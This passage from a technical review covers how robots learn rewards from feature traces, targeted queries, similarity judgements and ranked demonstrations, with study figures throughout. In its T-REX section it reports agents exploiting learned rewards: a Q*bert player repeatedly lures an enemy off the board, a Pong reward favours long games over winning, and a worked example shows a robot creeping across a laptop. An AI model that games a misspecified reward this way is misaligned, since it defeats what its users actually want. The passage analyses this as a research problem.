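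The learned features were also sensitive to the choice of input. Adding the nine numbers that describe the hand's orientation to the 27 coordinates made the personal-space and moved-laptop features noticeably worse. A robot's measurements tend to change together. When a person leads the hand away from a laptop, the elbow moves too, and ten traces aren't always enough for the network to learn which of the two the feature depends on. The researchers therefore trained on positions alone or on orientations alone, depending on the feature. An automatic rule for choosing between them trained the network briefly on half the traces, checked the result on the other half, and chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the network only the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects, it also learned the finer structure it had missed before.

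Four traces are therefore enough only once someone has narrowed down what the feature could depend on.

### Twelve people with a mouse

Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 users from their campus, all with a technical background, to test whether people who had not built the system could teach it. The pandemic ruled out work with the real arm, so participants dragged a simulated one with a cursor. They watched an instruction video, read a manual with examples of good and bad traces, and practised on one feature with guidance. After the researchers explained and displayed each feature, participants gave ten traces each for the table, laptop and personal-space features.

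The errors of the users' features were much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of untrained networks. The gap between users and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with 12 users that is weak evidence that they taught equally well. Participants thought they had taught the robot successfully, and the better teachers were more certain of this even before they saw the results. Several complained about the mouse, and one wrote, "I know what it wants, but the interface makes it difficult."

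The study tested whether people can convey a feature that someone has just described to them. A person who interrupts a robot at home has to work out what bothered them before they can trace it. The lapses of attention in Merker and colleagues' study suggest that this step may not be easy.

### Traces against demonstrations

The main comparison tested whether learning features first produces a better reward than learning everything from demonstrations. The baseline was deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network computes the reward directly from the robot's state.

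In the first set of tasks the robot knew two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered. Bobu and colleagues gave the rival access to the known features as well, and designed its demonstrations to be informative, with some of them concentrating on the missing feature. They matched the number of traces to the number of demonstrations, up to ten of each. A demonstration averaged 61 states and a trace 31, so ten demonstrations contained about 610 states and ten traces about 310. (The 2021 paper gives 39 states per trace for what appears to be the same experiment. By either count, the demonstrations contained more data.)

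FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. It improved as traces accumulated, while the rival method's reward did not consistently improve with more demonstrations, up to the ten tested, and varied a lot with the choice of demonstrations. Paths planned with FERL's reward also scored better on the true reward across 100 random pairs of start and goal.

In the second set, the robot started from nothing, and the true reward depended on one, two or three features. Demonstrations averaged 64 states, and the largest data budgets were as follows.

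| Features in the reward | Demonstrations alone | FERL |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 demonstrations, about 640 states | 10 traces and 1 demonstration, about 370 states |
| Two | 20 demonstrations, about 1,280 states | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations, about 750 states |
| Three | 30 demonstrations, about 1,920 states | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations, about 1,120 states |

With expert teachers, demonstrations alone eventually recovered the reward that depended only on height above the table, but FERL was more accurate on the two harder rewards. FERL's advantage in the planned paths was not significant over all three tasks combined, but it became significant when the researchers left out the easy height task.

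Counting states is a reasonable way to match the budgets, but it doesn't account for how the data was divided. FERL received its traces grouped by feature, which specified how many parts the reward had and which data belonged to each. The demonstrations had no such grouping. The method is designed to use this information, so its advantage reflects the person's knowledge of the features as well as the form of the data.

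The researchers then replaced the expert-taught features with those of the 12 novices. FERL still clearly beat the rival method when only one feature was missing, but it had no reliable advantage when the robot had to build the whole reward from novice features. A plausible reason is that the first setting combines one noisy feature with exact ones, while the second combines up to three noisy features and fits weights to them.

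Bobu and colleagues advise taking this null result "with a grain of salt", because the rival method learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm while the novices had used a mouse. The objection is fair, but experts also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set FERL's weights, so novices did not teach a complete reward in either setting. Novices may, as hoped, do better with their hands on the arm, but these experiments did not test that.

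The null result also points to a missing safeguard. FERL adds every feature it learns, and a bad one can make the reward worse. The researchers suggest checking whether the enlarged set of features explains the person's original input, or showing the person the learned feature and letting them reject it.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Every trace for the laptop feature begins in the state the person wants the robot to avoid. That is acceptable when the robot's hand is empty, but less so when it holds a knife or a full cup. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, Santos and colleagues (2024) therefore had the teacher wear a headset and move a virtual arm. For the table, laptop and personal-space features, they compared ten trials of ten traces each with the same number on a physical arm. The errors were similar, though for the laptop feature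 they were lower with the headset, which displayed a translucent column above the laptop to show the teacher exactly where to start. The researchers gave all the traces themselves, so the comparison tests the equipment and is weak evidence of how well novices would teach with it.

A virtual scene also lets the teacher move things other than the robot. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) presents FERRET, which learns from traces of this kind. The robot repeats the same motion while a person drags an object through the scene. If they drag a laptop away from the arm, only the laptop's position varies, so the trace becomes a series of near-minimal pairs. Dragging the arm away from the laptop would also move it away from the table edge, lengthen its path and change its posture, and each of these changes could explain the correction.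 By moving objects, the person can also express wishes that no movement of the arm could, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop.

FERL's original network takes in a fixed list of coordinates. FERRET's "relational" model instead computes, for each object, the hand's position relative to it, the object's type, and properties such as "open" or "fragile". One small network uses this information to score every object, and a smoothed maximum of the scores gives the feature's value. Since only relative positions count, moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the left is equivalent to moving the hand 10 centimetres to the right. Two other models represent the scene as a graph whose points are the hand, the objects and their corners, and have to learn which relations matter.

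The most informative test put a cup beside the laptop. The robot was supposed to avoid the laptop, and the cup didn't matter. With traces that moved the arm, no model identified which object mattered, and all of them learned high values around the places where both had stood. With traces that moved the laptop, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one. The graph models spread the high values over too wide an area, and FERL's original network failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

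A teacher might also separate the two objects by giving ordinary arm traces with the laptop in several places and the cup elsewhere, much as Bobu and colleagues did for the moved laptop. The teacher would then have to notice the ambiguity and rearrange the table between traces, whereas dragging the object creates the contrast during the movement.

No model was best at everything. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues gave arm traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. Every state along a "no preference" trace should have the same value. FERL's original network could not represent the difference because its input does not include whether a cup is open. The graph models did best with the closed cup, where their errors were close to zero.

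The researchers generated all the traces for these tests too, and did not run a user study. They plan to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. The results so far show that suitable traces contain the necessary information, but they don't show whether people would think of giving such traces.

### Concepts that are hard to trace

Some concepts are hard to teach with a feature trace. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort, which a person may recognise at once without knowing which movement would take a robot from the most comfortable state to the least. Slowing down near objects is less abstract, but it is harder to trace in enough different situations than distance is.

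Concepts with a sudden boundary cause a different problem. Suppose the robot's hand must not cross a line on the table, and its exact distance from the line doesn't matter. A trace of 31 states might have 16 on the forbidden side and 15 on the permitted side. Of its 465 pairs of states, 240 cross the line and differ in value, while the other 225 lie on one side and should be ties. FERL's assumption allows values to stay level along a trace, but its loss pushes the values in every pair apart, so it tends to turn the step into a slope. A minimal pair, with its two labelled cases, would describe this concept better. Bobu and colleagues say people might find such constraints cumbersome to teach with traces, and suggest combining traces with other kinds of input.

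Correlations among 36 input numbers already mislead the network, and the many thousands of values in a camera image are likely to mislead it more. The researchers propose compressing the input first, or borrowing methods from causal learning for finding relations that hold across different situations.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues later used FERL's loss, including the extra weight on ties, but collected answers about separate pairs of states instead of movements. Two other later methods still use ordered sequences, but take them from videos of experts at work instead of from someone deliberately teaching the robot, on the assumption that later frames show more progress.

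*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that processes images and text to put shuffled video frames back in order. The frames must be shuffled because a model that received them in sequence could score perfectly by rating each one above the last, whatever the frame showed. A game-playing program then earns reward when the model's ordering of its recent frames agrees with the order in which they occurred. In tests on two Game Boy games, this reward produced higher success rates than the other video-based rewards. But the model's ability to order frames did not always carry over to new levels. After training on the first level of the puzzle game Catrap, a model's ordering had a rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) of 0.90 with the true order on that level and −0.12 on the third.

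*TimeRewarder* (2025) learns from how far apart in time two frames are, as well as from their order. On nine tasks, programs trained with its reward did better than programs trained with the detailed reward built into the environment. Neither method can isolate a concept as a trace does, because both treat everything that changes while the expert works as progress. The mug, the laptop and the route are therefore mixed together, as in a demonstration.

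Language, by contrast, names the concept directly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system in which a language model edits the robot's list of features after a conversational correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The model writes code for distance to the laptop, broadens the feature to cover other electronics, and removes features that seem irrelevant. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations. In seven simple navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best), while a method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00.

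A laptop trace can't provide the broadening step, since the movement contains no information about phones. But that step relies on the language model's common sense, which, as the FLEX researchers acknowledge, works for widely shared preferences and breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. Someone who wants more room in front of them than at their sides, in specific proportions, may find that easier to show than to describe. The FLEX experiments did not compare FLEX with feature traces, so they don't show which would work better for such a person.

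## What else can a robot ask a person about a concept?

A feature trace requires a movement along which the concept steadily fades, and people can often judge a concept without being able to produce such a movement. A robot can instead show them two or three situations and ask about them. The wording matters a lot. If the robot asks "Which do you prefer?", the person judges everything at once, and the answer mixes the features and their trade-offs as much as a demonstration does. Researchers have therefore tried narrower questions, mostly to find out what matters to a person before asking how much it matters.

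### One stove, several temperatures

In the feature comparisons of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, the robot asks about a single feature. For two simulated positions of a robot arm, the question might be, "In which state does the robot better respect the feature of stove distance", given the context. Choosing a state doesn't mean the person prefers it overall, since the arm can be well away from the stove and still point a knife at someone.

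The answers train a calibrated feature, which is a function that takes the plain feature (such as distance from the stove) and the rest of the state and returns a new value between 0 and 1. The table gives some values from the rule the researchers wrote for their simulated person, where 1 means the robot fully respects the stove distance.

| Distance from stove (1 = furthest) | Stove off | Half heat | Full heat |
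|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight on stove distance can now stay the same at every temperature. With a weight of 2, moving from 0.8 to 1 adds nothing when the stove is off, 0.52 points at half heat and 1.52 at full heat. With the plain distance, the robot would need a new weight each time someone turned the dial.

Training uses the same loss as for feature traces. The network receives no labels showing which of the 23 numbers in the state are the relevant context. It has to learn from the answers that heat changes the value of stove distance and that the laptop's position does not.

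In simulation, the arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil, and each task had three features. The network first received 100 answers about a feature. The researchers then froze the calibrated feature and learned the weights of ten new rewards from ordinary preferences between states. The rival method also had 100 questions in the first stage, but all of them asked for ordinary preferences, in some versions spread over as many as 50 rewards.

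After five preferences about a new reward, using the calibrated stove feature in the block task put 80.2 per cent of test pairs in the correct order, compared with 65.3 per cent for the best rival. The researchers report this gap of 14.9 percentage points as "up to 15%". When context affected all three features, the gap after five or ten preferences was 3.9 to 9.8 points.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report that the rival method needed ten times as many preferences to reach the same accuracy. This difference applies only to the second stage. If one method needed 5 preferences and the other 50, adding the 100 questions from the first stage would bring the totals to 105 and 150. The advantage therefore depends on how often the person gives the robot a new task that uses the same features.

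Twelve people then taught the simulated robot how far a utensil should stay from a person and from the stove. They answered 100 questions per feature, which the researchers expected to take eight to ten minutes. Afterwards they rated four unlabelled versions of each feature, shown as coloured maps of its values, on a scale from 4 to 28. The plain distance averaged 12.3, while the learned versions averaged 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after all 100, so the second fifty answers raised the ratings little. These ratings don't test whether participants would be happier with the robot's behaviour.

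Seven of the twelve people described the same general rule, that the robot should stay further from the stove when it is hotter. The other five gave different rules. One made an exception for a robot holding a spatula, and another wanted a fixed circle around the stove.

In simulation, the method got the switched-off stove wrong, and the learned feature still varied with distance. The simulated heat could take any value from 0 to 1, so randomly chosen questions almost never showed a stove that was completely off, which is where the rule changes abruptly. The problem did not appear in the study with people, which used a limited number of heat settings. The researchers suggest choosing the questions more deliberately, or collecting many answers within one important context, as a trace does.

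### Asking for the reason

The stove question works only if someone already knows to ask about distance from the stove. Peng and colleagues start from an ordinary choice between two mushrooms. In their full method, the person also answers a question about each feature ("Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?") and describes which features were important. The loss weights the overall choice and the answers about features equally.

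In the earlier example, swapping the unmentioned feature in a preference for (0, 1) over (10, 2) produced a second preference, for (0, 2) over (10, 1). The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of unmentioned features. If two mushrooms differ in six features and the forager mentions two, the robot can swap the other four in 15 different combinations, so one answer gives 16 comparisons.

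Whether the new comparisons are true depends on how much the unmentioned features matter. Suppose the first value is poison, which lowers a mushroom's score by one point per unit, and the second is grit, which lowers it by $g$ points per unit. The original choice has an advantage of $10 + g$ points. After the swap the advantage is $10 - g$, so the new comparison is correct if $g$ is below 10. At $g = 12$, the forager would choose the poisonous mushroom with less grit, and the new comparison would be false. More generally, the swap is safe if the features that the person names outweigh all the others put together. If one of the four unmentioned features in the larger example matters and the forager forgot to name it, 8 of the 15 new comparisons swap it, and any of them could be wrong.

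Peng and colleagues considered a bolder version, which fills in any possible value for an unmentioned feature instead of only swapping the two values that occurred. That version assumes the feature is irrelevant in general, while the swap assumes only that it was irrelevant to this choice. At $g = 2$ the swap is still correct, but the bolder version could add the claim that (0, 9) is preferable to (10, 1), when (10, 1) is better by six points. The forager may have left out grit only because the two mushrooms had almost the same amount. The researchers chose the swap for this reason.

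Some preferences don't divide into features. Peng and colleagues mention a person who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounce. Features can also be hard to swap between examples. It is easy to swap the weights of two mushrooms on paper, but nobody can readily swap the toxicity of two texts without changing anything else.

With simulated answers, the full method needed fewer choices to learn an accurate reward than a method that used overall choices alone, and its lead was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on 20 flight-booking rewards using descriptions written by real people, which the language model GPT-4 had turned into lists of relevant features.

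In a further test, 36 people, split into three groups of 12, answered 30 mushroom questions each. The full method again learned the most accurate rewards. However, the researchers had given participants the scoring rule and taught them to calculate with it, so they could report their reasons more reliably than someone judging by their own taste.

People who made overall choices and answered questions about each feature took longer and found the task more frustrating than people who made only overall choices. A third group did all of this and also wrote descriptions, but showed no significant increase in time or frustration over the choices-only group. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing one's reasons is natural. But the third group had more to do than the group that answered feature questions without writing descriptions, so chance differences between groups of 12 seem at least as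 likely an explanation.

### Asking about what the person overlooked

A person may overlook a feature when comparing two whole paths, just as they may when demonstrating. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) build on their earlier method, which detected neglected features in demonstrations and asked the person to demonstrate again. In the new method, the robot does more of the work: it chooses two paths and asks which one the person prefers.

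The robot first sorts its features into those it learned well from the demonstrations, those the demonstrations neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the first group, starts afresh on the second, and assumes that the weights in the third are close to zero. It then asks the person to compare the two paths that should reduce its uncertainty the most. Since nearly all the uncertainty concerns the neglected features, the two paths tend to differ in those. The robot can also name the features it is unsure about and add, "Please focus on these features when comparing the two trajectories."

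This request changes how the robot interprets the answer:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,[\phi_i(A) - \phi_i(B)]\right)}$$

As before, $\theta_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the person's attention to it. Without the request, the robot assumes the person attends equally to every feature. With it, the robot sets $\beta_i$ to zero for all features except the neglected ones, so the answer affects only those features' weights.

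In simulation, the corrected starting point alone improved the robot's reward over standard active preference learning by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions, in the case where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at that person.

When only one feature had been neglected, performance with the request to focus peaked after a few questions and then fell. The answers gave a lot of information about that feature but none about how to balance it against the others. Because the method limits the overall size of the weights, increasing the weight on the neglected feature also shrank the weights that the demonstrations had taught correctly. A robot that asks about one feature in isolation eventually has to ask about the trade-off too, and Merker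 and colleagues leave the timing of that change to later work.

Twelve people tried the method on the coffee-carrying task, answering ten questions for each neglected feature. Correcting the starting point and asking people to focus on one feature each improved the learned reward significantly, and doing both improved it more than expected from their separate effects. Participants found the questions easier when asked to focus, although two disliked concentrating on one feature. The researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features throughout, so the study did not test what happens when that list is wrong. In simulation, a robot that mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one discarded what it had learned and started with worse paths.

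### Which two are alike?

People can't always name the features they use, and with *SIRL* they only have to pick the two most similar of three paths. A network turns each path into a short list of numbers, and the distance $d$ between two paths is the squared distance between their lists. If the person pairs $P_1$ with $P_2$ and leaves out $N$, the loss is

$$L = \max\big(d(P_1,P_2) - d(P_1,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big) + \max\big(d(P_2,P_1) - d(P_2,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

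Each half covers one of the paired paths, and is zero when that path is further from the third path, $N$, than from its partner by at least the margin $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are 2 apart, $P_1$ is 1.5 from $N$, and $P_2$ is 4 from $N$. The first half is 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5. The second is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, which counts as 0. Training therefore pulls the pair together and pushes $P_1$ away from $N$. It doesn't push $P_2$ further from $N$, because $P_2$ already clears the margin.

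The robot can combine these answers even when they come from people who want different things. One person might want the robot to keep a full mug away from the laptop, while another wants an almost empty mug beside it to leave the rest of the table clear. They would rank a path near the laptop and a path far from it in opposite order, but both would say that two paths over the laptop are alike. The network can therefore learn from both people's answers that closeness to the laptop matters. Each person then answers ordinary preference questions to show whether they consider closeness good or bad.

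The method needs many similarity answers before it saves any work. In a simulated robot arm task, each path consisted of 2,037 numbers, which the network compressed to six. After 100 similarity answers, its representation was no better for learning rewards than an untrained network's. After 1,000, it did better than all the alternatives, including networks trained on the same number of preference questions. Some of the preference-trained networks did worse than the untrained one, apparently because they had picked up accidental patterns.

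Ten people later gave 100 similarity answers each about paths that differed in height above the table and distance from a laptop. Their pooled answers produced a representation that predicted these two features about twice as well as an untrained network, and rewards built on it predicted people's choices significantly better. The results barely changed when the researchers tested the representation on a person whose similarity answers they had left out, which supports the idea that a robot can use answers from some people to learn a representation that works for others. But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation, and some participants struggled when both features changed at once. To decide whether two paths of equal height are more alike than two at equal distance from the laptop, a person has to weigh height against distance, so the answer again depends on their preferences.

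Triplets can also come from a ranking, but then they lose some of this neutrality. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, have a person rank three videos of a robot from best to worst. The program takes the best as a reference $i$ and assumes that the second, $j$, is more like it than the third, $k$:

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

Here $d$ measures how much the program has to change the frames of one video, in the network's representation, to match those of the other. Someone with the opposite taste would reverse the ranking and make the worst video the reference, so the representation is specific to one person's preference. After training, the robot earns reward for frames that match an expert video of the behaviour the person wants.

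In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how many rankings this takes. A simulated arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. It succeeded about 70 per cent of the time with 150 simulated rankings, 58 per cent with 50 and 45 per cent with 25. A network that predicted the reward directly from images barely reached 10 per cent with the same 150 rankings, though the comparison is somewhat uneven because the matching method also had ten expert videos. On a real arm, 20 human rankings per task were enough to generate many more artificial ones, which reduced the human feedback needed fivefold. This saves useful time, since Tian and colleagues estimate that collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day.

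### Learning without asking

Answering similarity questions is a chore, and it brings users no closer to having the robot they want. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) collect comparable information while people customise a robot. Twenty-five participants designed signals for Kuri, a small home robot that was helping them find lost items. Each signal combined a video, a sound and a head movement. A search page showed participants up to 100 options at a time, and they tried some on the robot and ignored the rest.

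The program forms triplets from two behaviours that a person tried and one they ignored, or one they tried and two they ignored, and applies the same loss as *SIRL*. Each person tried about 73 behaviours, spending 9 seconds on each, whereas choosing a favourite from three options took 27 seconds. The faster method gives vaguer information, because two sounds that someone ignored may have nothing in common, and people sometimes tried a behaviour only to find out what the robot could do. Dennler and colleagues rely on patterns across many users to outweigh this noise.

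Forty-two other people then ranked signals, and the researchers measured how quickly a simple reward could approach each person's favourite. They compared seven representations, each in five sizes, for each type of signal. A version that used the exploratory data was best in 13 of the 15 comparisons. In 12 of those, the network had also learned to compress and reconstruct the behaviours, and the exploratory data alone was best in only one. For predicting people's rankings of head movements, the exploratory data did no better than an untrained network. The method also depends on curiosity, and owners may stop exploring once they have found settings they like.

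### From object positions to camera data

A kitchen robot's depth camera gives it a point cloud, a set of measured points on the visible surfaces of objects, rather than a list of distances. Learning a concept such as "near" or "upright" directly from this data can take tens of thousands of labelled examples. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues reduce the labelling people must do by using a simulator, which contains the exact position and size of every object.

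The person labels each simulated scene 1 if it shows the concept and 0 if it does not. A small network learns the concept from the objects' exact positions, orientations and sizes. It then labels 80,000 new scenes, and a larger network learns to reproduce those labels from the point clouds alone. Both networks use the standard loss for yes-or-no labels, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with a single score in place of the difference between two scores. Outside the simulator, the robot needs only the larger network.

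Random scenes rarely show concepts such as "above", so the robot mixes them with scenes where the small network is most unsure, close to the boundary of the concept. It also makes slight changes to earlier positive examples and asks about the results, some of which will form near-minimal pairs with the originals. Before any of this, it asks whether the concept concerns one object or two, whether absolute or relative position matters, and whether size matters. The answers shorten the list of inputs, and asking these questions sped up learning for all nine concepts in the study.

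After 500 labels, the larger network classified at least 80 per cent of test scenes correctly for most concepts, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A network that learned from point clouds and human labels alone eventually reached about 70 per cent for "near" and two versions of "above". It stayed close to 50 per cent on the other six concepts, including "upright", which depend on an object's orientation as well as its position.

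The person could also arrange the scenes instead of only labelling them. This took 200 examples to reach 80 per cent, but an expert needed ten minutes to arrange 100 scenes and two minutes to label 100. At that pace, arranging 200 scenes takes 20 minutes and labelling 500 takes ten, so labelling takes less time even though each label is less informative.

Bobu and colleagues simulated the answers in all these tests. The small network coped in most cases when they randomly reversed between 1 and 10 per cent of the labels. Real people probably make more of their mistakes on doubtful cases, such as a mug that is only just near the plate, and the robot chooses to ask about those scenes most often.

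## Can ranked demonstrations teach more than the best of them shows?

Copying limits a learner to the teacher's skill. If a person's best attempt at carrying a mug passes 15 centimetres from the laptop, a robot that imitates it will also pass at 15 centimetres. Inverse reinforcement learning does little better, because it looks for a reward that makes the person's behaviour close to optimal. But if the person also makes attempts at 5 and 10 centimetres and ranks the three from worst to best, clearance rises along the ranking. The robot can infer that more clearance is better and plan a route at 30 centimetres, which nobody has shown it.

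The ranking shows which direction is better but not where to stop. Someone who wants 20 centimetres and no more would have put the three attempts in the same order. Going beyond the best attempt therefore requires assuming that whatever improved from the worst attempt to the best is what the person cares about, and that more of it is still better.

### Twelve poor games

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX. In their experiments with Atari video games it worked as follows:

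1. Take 12 recorded games and rank them from worst to best, which gives 66 ordered pairs.
2. Cut 6,000 pairs of short clips from these games, each pair equal in length, and label the clip from the better game as the better clip.
3. Train a network that gives every state a reward $\hat r(s)$, so that the better clip has the higher total.
4. Use reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, to find a way of playing that collects as much of the learned reward as possible.

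The third step uses the Bradley–Terry loss and scores each clip by its total reward, $\sum_{s \in \tau} \hat r(s)$. Small differences between states add up, so if each of 50 states in one clip earns 0.02 more than its counterpart in the other, the totals differ by 1, and the model gives the first clip a 0.73 probability of being better.

Many clip labels are wrong, since a good game contains bad moments. The researchers accepted this to get thousands of training pairs. They also never let the clip from the better game start earlier than the clip from the worse one, so that the network would not be trained to rate the opening of a good game above the late stages of a poor one.

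The researchers recorded games played by partly trained programs and ranked the games by their true scores. They hid the score and the number of lives from the network.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

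T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, though each of its scores is the best of three training runs. A high score also doesn't prove that the learned reward was right. When the researchers applied the rewards to play much better than the demonstrations, the predictions followed the true scores closely in five of the games. In Q*bert, which was not one of the five, the program had learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones.

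T-REX failed completely in Hero, a maze game with several objectives, and again in Montezuma's Revenge when it learned from human novices. *SPLASH!* (2025) suggests that different sections of a long game are hard to compare.

In tests with simulated robots, T-REX could far outperform the best demonstration it learned from, but it did not always do so. It learned from the worst recordings of a two-legged runner, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5, and then covered 46.9. Like the demonstrators, it crawled, only faster. A program trained on the true reward covered 199 on the same task. With a four-legged robot, T-REX reached only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

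### Rankings with mistakes

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with attempts in the wrong order. They repeatedly swapped neighbours in a ranked list of nine attempts by a one-legged hopping robot, and performance held up until about 15 per cent of the pairs were wrong, or about five of the 36. Swapping neighbours mostly misorders attempts of similar quality, which is probably the least harmful kind of mistake.

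In a harder test, crowd workers compared the Atari recordings two at a time, and the researchers took the majority of six answers for each pair. Between 59 and 88 per cent of these labels were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Label accuracy alone did not predict success. T-REX scored 3,457 in Beam Rider with 63 per cent of labels correct, but in Pong, with 80 per cent correct, it scored −13, well below the best demonstration.

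For the simulated robots, the researchers also tried ranking demonstrations without a judge. They recorded a program while it learned and assumed that later attempts were better than earlier ones. On most tasks the results were comparable to those from true rankings.

### Making a ranking out of noise

Later in 2019, three of the four T-REX researchers gave a theoretical reason for using rankings in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019). They pointed out that a single expert demonstration may reveal very little about the reward. Suppose an expert can carry the mug around the laptop, over its edge or across the keyboard, and chooses to go around. A reward of 1 for going around and 0 for both other routes explains this choice. If someone then blocks the way around, the robot has no reason to prefer the edge to the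 keyboard. Ranking all three routes requires a reward that distinguishes between them.

A strict ranking also excludes the reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any single demonstration but can't place one attempt above another.

When a reward is a weighted sum of features, each ranked pair of demonstrations rules out every set of weights that would reverse their order. Brown and colleagues calculate that a random comparison removes about half of the remaining sets of weights, so seven comparisons would remove 99 per cent. They acknowledge that random comparisons are not feasible in practice. If a series of attempts improves in every respect at once, its comparisons all rule out much the same sets of weights, and many others remain.

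Their method, D-REX, needs no human rankings. It first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then makes the policy worse by replacing a share $\epsilon$ of its actions with random ones. For Atari, the researchers used five noise levels, from 2 to 100 per cent, and recorded 20 games at each. Every game with less noise ranks above every game with more, which gives 4,000 ordered pairs. T-REX then learns a reward from these pairs.

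If the imitating policy picks the best action with probability $\beta$, and there are many actions to choose from, its error rate with noise is about

$$1 - \beta(1 - \epsilon)$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, errors rise from 20 per cent without noise to 60 per cent at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and nearly 100 per cent when all actions are random. More errors usually mean worse results, and in the researchers' tests performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this pattern may not hold in more complex tasks. For instance, a robot that falls over at the slightest disturbance does about equally badly at 25 and 75 per cent noise, so the order of those attempts means little.

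D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, with Pong the exception.

### One hundred small grids

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which keeps a large sample of the rewards that fit a ranking instead of settling on one. The researchers compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which also keeps many candidate rewards but infers them from unranked demonstrations. They tested both on 100 random six-by-six grids with four yes-or-no features. The suboptimal demonstrations were random walks, which the researchers ranked by their true reward. The table gives the average policy loss with 20 demonstrations. Policy loss is how much less reward the resulting plan earns than the best possible plan.

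| Method | Demonstrations | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | Ranked random walks | 0.006 |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Random walks | 3.078 |
| A version that accepts "good" and "bad" labels | Random walks, top and bottom 10 per cent labelled | 0.843 |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Optimal | 0.009 |
| Bayesian REX | Optimal, ranked above random walks | 0.034 |

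The gap between 0.006 and 3.078 is large but not very informative, because Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes a nearly optimal demonstrator, not a random walk, and it did not receive the ranking. A fairer comparison is with its loss of 0.009 on optimal demonstrations. By that measure, 20 ranked random walks were about as useful as 20 optimal demonstrations. With only five of each, the ranked walks did much worse, with a loss of 0.421 against 0.033.

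The conditions suited rankings because the order contained no mistakes and the learner already had the four relevant features. Random walks also combine those features in many ways, so two features are unlikely to rise steadily together. They are more likely to do so across attempts by a person who is gradually improving.

### When something else rises with the ranking

Suppose a person carries the mug past the laptop three times, more carefully each time. Clearance $C$ rises from 1 to 2 to 3, in units of 5 centimetres. Careful movement is slow, so duration $D$ also rises from 1 to 2 to 3, in units of 5 seconds. The learner fits the reward $R = aC + bD$. Both features rise by the same amount with each attempt, so the loss depends only on the sum $a + b$, and training that starts with both weights at zero ends with $a = b$. But the person cares only about clearance. The robot now compares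 two new routes.

| Route | Clearance | Duration | Learned reward ($a = b = 1$) | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and brisk | 4 | 2 | 6 | **4** |
| Creeping across the laptop | 0 | 10 | **10** | 0 |

Although the learned reward ranks all three demonstrations correctly, the robot moves very slowly across the laptop. The size of the table limits clearance, but nothing limits duration, so a search for high reward produces a motion that lasts far longer than any of the demonstrations.

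It helps if the person adds a slow, close pass (clearance 1, duration 4) and ranks it below the middle attempt. Then $a + 4b < 2a + 2b$, so $b$ must be less than half of $a$, which is just enough for the wide route to win. But if $b$ is 0.4 times $a$, a crawl lasting 20 units still beats the wide route, by $8a$ to $4.8a$. The person could remove the problem by ranking two attempts that differ only in duration as equal, which makes $b$ zero.

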